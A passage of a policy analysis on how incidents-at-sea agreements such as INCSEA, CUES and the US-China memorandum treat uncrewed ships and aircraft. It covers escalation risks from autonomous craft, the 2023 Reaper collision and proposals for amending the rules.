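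The opposing worry is a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other too fast for people to intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this fear and a related one, that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation at the tactical level. The term "flash war" recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply before they recovered, all within about half an hour.

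A simple model can show when speed is dangerous. Suppose each reply is *k* times as forceful as the attack that provoked it, so that after *n* replies the force is *k*^*n* times what it was at the start. Suppose also that senior officers need five minutes to notice and stop the exchange. In that time, remote pilots who reply once a minute make five replies, while autonomous craft that reply every ten seconds make 30.

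If *k* is 1.2, so that each side replies with slightly more force than it met, the pilots end up at about 2.5 times the original force and the machines at about 237 times. If *k* is 0.8, the pilots' exchange falls to about a third of its original force and the machines' to about a thousandth. These numbers are invented, but speed seems to magnify whatever rule the craft follow. Autonomous craft that always replied with less force than they met would end a fight sooner than people could. But they would have to judge how forceful each action was, and a warning burst across the bow can look a lot like a burst that missed.

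The model also leaves out the limits of the craft. Two small boats with a machine gun each cannot reach 237 times the original force, because one of them would sink or run out of ammunition first. A chain reaction can grow only if the craft can call on other weapons, including those on crewed ships. The AI system in Lamparth and colleagues' game could do that, since it connected every defensive weapon on the ships of a carrier group.

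## Incidents-at-sea agreements and uncrewed craft

The rules that owners give their automated craft will determine whether the craft calm a fight or make it worse, and rival governments could agree on some of those rules in advance. Navies already have agreements of this kind for crewed ships and aircraft. The oldest is the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The Pacific has had a looser set of rules since 2014. These agreements were written with sailors and pilots in mind, and some of their definitions leave out drones.

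### The 1972 agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and ships and aircraft of both countries made threatening movements, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Washington proposed talks in March 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. There were collisions in April 1970 and October 1971. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions, because they discussed practical matters and kept politics out of the talks. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the resulting agreement during the Moscow summit of May 1972.

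INCSEA regulates how close the two navies' ships come to each other and what they do there. It does not limit how many ships either country has or stop either navy from spying on the other. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out its main provisions. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other navy's formations. A ship shadowing another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, without "embarrassing or endangering" the ships it watches. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They also may not launch objects towards those ships or shine lights on their bridges. Aircraft commanders must use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not simulate attacks on them, perform aerobatics over ships or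 drop hazardous objects near them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

The agreement does not say how many metres "well clear" means. It set up a committee to study fixed distances, but the similar agreement that Britain signed with the Soviet Union in 1986 still had none. Experienced captains can work with a vague phrase, and so can remote pilots who have a good picture of the scene. But the designers of an autonomous craft would have to turn it into a number, and two navies could easily choose different ones.

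After a collision or other incident, the American navy informs the Russian naval attaché in Washington, and the Russian navy informs the American one in Moscow. The two navies also meet every year to review the past year's incidents. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* cites Russian interceptions of American aircraft as a typical subject. In April 2016, Russian attack planes flew within an estimated 30 feet of the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The navies held their review in Moscow that June, and the two countries agreed to uphold the pact, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). The navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

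### Whether it worked

FAS quotes John Lehman, navy secretary under Ronald Reagan, as saying that incidents were far rarer by 1985 than before the agreement. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), relying on a study from the same year, similarly concludes that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not stop.

This compares the periods before and after the agreement, and American-Soviet relations also improved in the early 1970s, which could have made captains more careful without any agreement. But relations were bad again by the early 1980s, and Lehman was still praising the arrangement then, which makes it more likely that the agreement itself helped. Lehman had reason to speak well of his own navy's diplomacy, though he was not sympathetic to the Soviet Union. Counts of incidents also depend on crews reporting them. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told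 its units, in its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information*, that they were underreporting incidents with Russia.

CNAS gives Soviet "shouldering" of American ships in the 1980s as an example of a broken agreement, but the case it cites, from February 1988, is a poor one. Soviet warships bumped two American ships sailing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, and INCSEA applies only outside territorial waters. The incident is better evidence of a gap in the area the agreement covers. Such a gap would matter more in the South China Sea, where China claims most of the water that other states regard as open to everyone.

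Twelve NATO members, including the United States, made incidents-at-sea agreements with the Soviet Union, according to European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union also made an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covers lasers, interference with command networks, and troops, ships or aircraft that enter the other country's territory by mistake.

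### The Pacific rules

The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a biennial meeting of the region's navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in 2014. Twenty-one countries have joined, including China, the United States, Japan, the Philippines and Russia. China had opposed earlier drafts because they referred to legal standing, and the code it accepted is voluntary. CUES relies heavily on the COLREGs and on signals and radio frequencies that mariners already use. A U.S. Department of Defense instruction names both CUES and INCSEA as examples of warning procedures that American military aircraft must observe, so the voluntary code has some force within the American armed forces.

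Also in 2014, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe behaviour in encounters at sea and in the air, which refers to CUES for guidance. They added a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, notes that under the memorandum commanders should not shine lights at the other side's bridges or lasers at its personnel. Neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent. Because the memorandum is an understanding between two ministries and not a treaty, no court would rule on a breach. Chinese warships have since come dangerously close to American ships more than once, according to CNAS.

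| Text | Binding in law? | Uncrewed aircraft | Uncrewed ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA, 1972 | Yes | Outside the definition | Warships outside it, auxiliaries arguable |
| US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, 1989 | Yes | Inside the definition | Arguable |
| CUES, 2014 | No | Mentioned | Outside the definition of a warship |
| US-China memorandum, 2014, and supplement, 2015 | No, a political commitment | Ambiguous | Apparently outside the definition |

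The entries for the Pacific texts follow Shugart's and CNAS's readings. If the memorandum's rule against salvage had clearly covered uncrewed craft, China's removal of the American glider in December 2016 would have broken a promise its own defence ministry had made.

### Definitions that need a crew

The British-Soviet agreement shows in detail how the exclusion works, and Raynova found that the various agreements with Moscow differ only slightly from the American one. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Prevention of Incidents at Sea beyond the Territorial Sea* (1987) defines an aircraft as any "military manned" craft, heavier or lighter than air, except spacecraft. Much like the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it requires a warship to be "manned by a crew" under military discipline.

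However, the second part of the definition of "ship" covers auxiliary ships belonging to the armed forces and does not require them to have a crew. A government could argue that an uncrewed survey or supply vessel is an auxiliary and so is protected by the agreement. The drafters were surely thinking of crewed tankers and tugs, but their wording doesn't exclude this argument.

The 1989 agreement has no such condition for aircraft. *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) defines an aircraft as "any military aircraft of the armed forces" except spacecraft. It protects "equipment" as well as "personnel", and it defines a commander as the individual with authority to command or lead a craft, without requiring that person to be on board. A Reaper and its remote pilot easily fit these definitions.

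On 27 May 2021, Britain and Russia signed a protocol in Moscow to amend their incidents-at-sea agreement. The second article of *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2021) simply deletes the word "manned" from the definition of aircraft. The amendment does not change the definition of a warship, so an uncrewed warship would still fall outside the agreement. The protocol was not yet in force when the British government presented it to Parliament in June 2021.

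Russia may have been willing to make the same change with Washington. In August 2017, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov mentioned INCSEA as an agreement the two countries could refresh, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. His remark does not show that he had drones in mind. But the protocol with Britain shows that Moscow was prepared, at least on paper, to treat crewed and uncrewed aircraft alike less than two years before a Russian fighter hit an American Reaper.

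### A fighter dumps fuel on a drone

Shugart claims that the Russian pilots who dumped fuel on the Reaper and flew in front of it in March 2023 would have broken INCSEA if the Reaper had carried a crew. The agreement's wording mostly supports this claim, though only through a general phrase.

The rules on aircraft bind "commanders of aircraft" when they approach "aircraft and ships of the other Party". A Reaper is not an aircraft as the agreement defines the term, so the commander of a Su-27 has no such duty when approaching one, and the lack of a crew makes no other legal difference.

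If the aircraft had been an MC-12 with four people aboard, the ban on dropping objects would not have covered the fuel dumping, because it applies only to objects that are hazardous to ships or to navigation, and fuel is hardly an "object". The ban on aerobatics also protects only ships. The ban on simulated attacks does protect aircraft, but it concerns the pretended use of weapons, which dumping fuel is not. That leaves the duty to use "the greatest caution and prudence" in approaching. Repeatedly crossing close in front of a slow propeller plane while spraying fuel at it is very hard to reconcile with that duty, so Shugart's conclusion holds.

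Under the British protocol the result would be firmer and would not depend on whether the aircraft had a crew. The protocol forbids aircraft to drop things towards the other side's aircraft if this could endanger them or their flight. (The English version omits the noun for what must not be dropped.) But it also requires each side's ships and aircraft to show maximum caution in areas where the other has announced dangerous activities. Russia could have cited that rule in reply if it had really announced the closed zone it claimed.

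The 1989 agreement gives the United States another argument. It covers actions that hamper the signals and information systems "providing for the control" of equipment in ways that could damage it. Fuel on a Reaper's antenna might qualify, and jamming its control link certainly could. Fuel on its camera is a weaker case, since Russia could reply that the camera gathers intelligence. The complaint procedure also fits drones badly, because it allows personnel "in proximity to" the other side's forces to ask them to stop, and the Reaper's crew may be thousands of kilometres away.

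The drone had some legal protection in any case. Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law* concludes that the Russian pilots almost certainly violated the duty of "due regard", which requires every state using the high seas to respect other states' use of them. The article does not treat the Reaper's lack of a crew as an obstacle to that conclusion. It reaches a less certain conclusion about whether the collision was an illegal use of force, because the pilots may not have meant to hit the drone.

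Because no crew was aboard, the collision fell outside the agreement that has specific rules, an attaché channel and a yearly meeting. This did not make Russia's conduct lawful, but it left only a broad principle that lawyers can argue over for years.

Better wording probably would not have kept the Russian jets away. CNAS thinks such rules probably would not have prevented the collision, since nothing stops a state that wants to break them. The 1986 agreement applied to the British Rivet Joint, a crewed military aircraft over international waters, yet a Russian pilot released a missile near it in September 2022. The six-metre passes of April 2026 are just as hard to reconcile with the "greatest caution and prudence" the agreement requires.

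### A drone circles a warship

The same definition exempts a drone when it is the one doing the harassing. The bans on simulated attacks, aerobatics and dropped objects bind the commanders of "aircraft". A crewed plane that dived at a Russian or American destroyer, or flew loops over its deck, would break the 1972 agreement, but a drone doing the same would not.

Ships have similarly few obligations toward drones. The agreement forbids ships to aim their guns at passing ships but not at aircraft, so this clause does not stop a captain from aiming at a drone or a crewed plane overhead. The British protocol closes both gaps. It forbids ships to aim weapons towards aircraft, with or without a crew, and requires operators of uncrewed aircraft to exercise the same caution as pilots.

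A captain might prefer a laser or a jammer to a gun. The 1989 agreement forbids using a laser in a way that could damage equipment, so burning out a drone's camera would be a breach, but dazzling it briefly might not be. Shugart finds no rule between China and the United States on blinding an uncrewed craft's sensors or jamming its controls, because the memorandum's rule on lasers protects people.

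The general duty of due regard still binds the state that sent the drone, but it sets no distance at which a circling drone violates it. In practice, a captain will decide by whether he feels threatened. The United States and Iran had no incidents-at-sea agreement when an American fighter destroyed the Shahed near the *Abraham Lincoln* in February 2026, and CUES does not include Iran. Even if such agreements had applied, the carrier's officers would have found little in them about what the drone was allowed to do.

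INCSEA requires a ship engaged in surveillance to keep a safe distance and take early action to avoid endangering the ships it is watching. The rule does not require a lookout or a helmsman, so software could follow it once somebody had chosen the distance. However, the rule applies only to ships, and it is unclear whether an uncrewed boat counts as one.

### A drone does not answer

Most of the rules on communication could work without anyone on board. Ships manoeuvring in sight of each other must use the standard signals by flag, sound or light, or speak on a common radio channel. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5711.96C* (2008) lists supplementary signals for its crews to use when they meet Russian ships. A drone boat could send any of these signals automatically, or relay a voice from shore by satellite.

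Some wording does assume people on the spot. Under the 1989 agreement, "aircrews" are to listen on an emergency frequency whenever aircraft of the two sides come into visual contact. The Reaper's pilots are aircrew in the ordinary sense, and the rule is workable if the drone carries a suitable radio and relays the sound to them. Shugart warns that many uncrewed craft may not be able to communicate on the usual frequencies. If radio fails, the agreement provides for visual signals, which don't help when nobody is watching the camera or the link has dropped.

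The British protocol requires ships of the two navies to make contact when they come within 20 cables (two nautical miles) of each other by day, or 30 cables (three nautical miles) at night, so staying silent would be a breach. An uncrewed vessel that counted as a ship would breach this rule if its radio relay broke down.

The list of special signals attached to the 1986 agreement includes two that come close to covering drones. One means that the sender has unattached survey equipment in the water, and gives its direction. The other means that the sender is recovering such equipment, as the *Bowditch* was when the Chinese boat took its glider, although the list was not part of any agreement with China. Both signals come from a crewed ship nearby. The list has a signal for broken steering, but none for a craft that has lost contact with the people responsible for it.

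That last message is the one a captain most needs when a drone ignores his hail. Its operators may be ignoring him, their link may have failed, or the craft may never have had a suitable radio. Turkey said in 2015 that it had warned a drone three times before shooting it down, and its forces had no way of knowing which explanation applied.

### What CNAS proposed

CNAS suggested filling these gaps in three steps. The United States would first declare that it will apply the Pacific rules to uncrewed craft, while allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines did the same for CUES. The United States would then ask China to make small amendments to the existing memoranda. A fuller agreement would follow. The study, which Shugart summarised in his article, looked five to fifteen years ahead.

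The amendments would be the easiest part to write. They would extend the definitions to uncrewed ships and aircraft, as the British protocol did for uncrewed aircraft, and bar each side from blinding the other's navigation sensors or interfering with its control links. Standard signals and working frequencies would let a crewed ship communicate with an uncrewed one, directly or through its operators.

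A drone would broadcast a loss-of-control signal when it had, in Shugart's phrase, "gone rogue". India could have used one in December 2017, when its drone strayed over the Chinese border. But a state could also abuse the signal by sending a drone into a rival's harbour for a close look and having it broadcast a fault, much as Russia blamed a malfunction for the missile near the Rivet Joint. The rival could not tell whether the signal was true. An honest owner might also hesitate to use it, because the broadcast would give any nearby ship a good excuse to haul the drone on board.

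Exclusion zones would keep armed drones out of certain areas. Shugart doubts that either government would accept permanent limits on named areas, so he suggests that one or both militaries announce zones when tension rises. Radar can show whether a craft is inside a zone, and an observer can sometimes see whether an aircraft carries weapons under its wings. But a boat with explosives in its hull, like the one that sank the *Contship Jet*, would look like a survey boat. A zone closed to all uncrewed craft would be easier to police, but the country that relied more on drones for surveillance would lose more from it.

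CNAS also wants both sides to promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submersibles. This would be the only promise that neither side could suspend. The danger is that another navy might lift a nuclear-armed craft out of the sea, or that its owners might lose contact with it. But CNAS says a rival could not readily check whether a drone carries nuclear weapons. One expert it interviewed also noted that the Pentagon's policy is not to discuss whether particular ships carry them.

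### Objections

According to CNAS, a rival can check where a drone is, how it moves, what lights and markings it has, and what it broadcasts, but cannot readily check whether a person or software is in control, under what circumstances the drone would fire, or who owns it. The checkable items matter most for avoiding collisions, and agreements built on them could work much as INCSEA did. The items that are hard to check matter most for the danger that RAND's game pointed to, of autonomous weapons reacting faster than anyone can intervene, and an incidents agreement could do little about that.

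China's attitude makes verification harder still. CNAS reports that Beijing tends to see inspections as favoring the stronger side and wants trust to come before verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will build trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements, which is a reason to start with CUES. Shugart concedes that a declaration by the United States and its allies could make China more suspicious.

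Some governments may also not want their rivals' drones to be protected. Shugart describes the loss of a drone as a possible "pressure-release valve" that lets states push each other in a crisis without killing anyone. Lin-Greenberg's officers treated it much the same way. If an agreement gave drones the same standing as crewed aircraft, shooting one down would breach it, and the owner might feel more obliged to respond. CNAS warns that a breach during a crisis could be used to justify escalation.

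This objection is strong against a rule that forbids any interference with drones, but much weaker against rules on flying and steering. Rules on close approaches protect the crew of any crewed craft involved, so a government could accept minimum distances for its own people's safety and remain free to jam or even shoot down a rival's drone.

Beijing has a different reason to resist. Shugart writes that Chinese officials deliberately make American operations near China seem risky in order to discourage them, and that they treat military hotlines as a reward for good behaviour. From that point of view, a safety agreement is a concession, because it would make close surveillance safer, and so easier to continue, even though China has not accepted the surveillance as legitimate. Drones already remove the risk to American crews, and protecting the drones as well would remove most of China's remaining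 leverage.

*The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from SCSPI, a Beijing research group that tracks American military activity, objects to Washington setting the rules and argues that a drone may not be a vessel because a vessel must transport something, presumably people. That reading would weaken the case for immunity, but it would apply to Chinese craft too. China now sends its own drones past Japan's westernmost island, and a rule that protected American drones off Hainan would also protect those, so China's interest in such a rule should grow as its drone fleet does.

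The agreements may also fail when governments need them most. After running a tabletop exercise on a crisis, CNAS concluded that one or both sides might set the rules aside, partly because drones are useful for low-stakes confrontation. CNAS would let either side suspend everything except the nuclear promise at any time. That is realistic, but the suspension would itself be alarming. If a government announced during a crisis that it no longer considered itself bound, its rival would expect attacks on drones and might withdraw or arm its own.

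Weak rules can still limit the damage. India and China had several agreements on their disputed border, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020, and people died. CNAS suggests that the agreements kept the death toll down, because troops with orders to keep weapons away from the border fought with fists and clubs. Both sides now regularly break those agreements, so the effect may not last.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

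The US and Chinese militaries have had a forum for maritime safety since they signed an agreement in January 1998, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. CNAS wanted to use it to negotiate the amendments. But the forum is for consultation, and contacts have stopped when relations soured. The two countries' military leaders went more than a year without speaking before December 2023.

Most of the new diplomacy in 2026 was about artificial intelligence. Axios reported that after a summit in September the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help if an autonomous craft attacked by mistake, because one government could quickly tell the other that it had not ordered the attack. It would have no obvious bearing on remotely piloted drones, which have made up most of the craft in gray-zone encounters.

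Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

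None of these announcements, as reported, sets a distance, a signal or a radio frequency for encounters between drones, or between drones and crewed craft. Even a written promise of human control would not set such rules, because a person ashore could steer a drone into a dive at a destroyer without breaking the promise.
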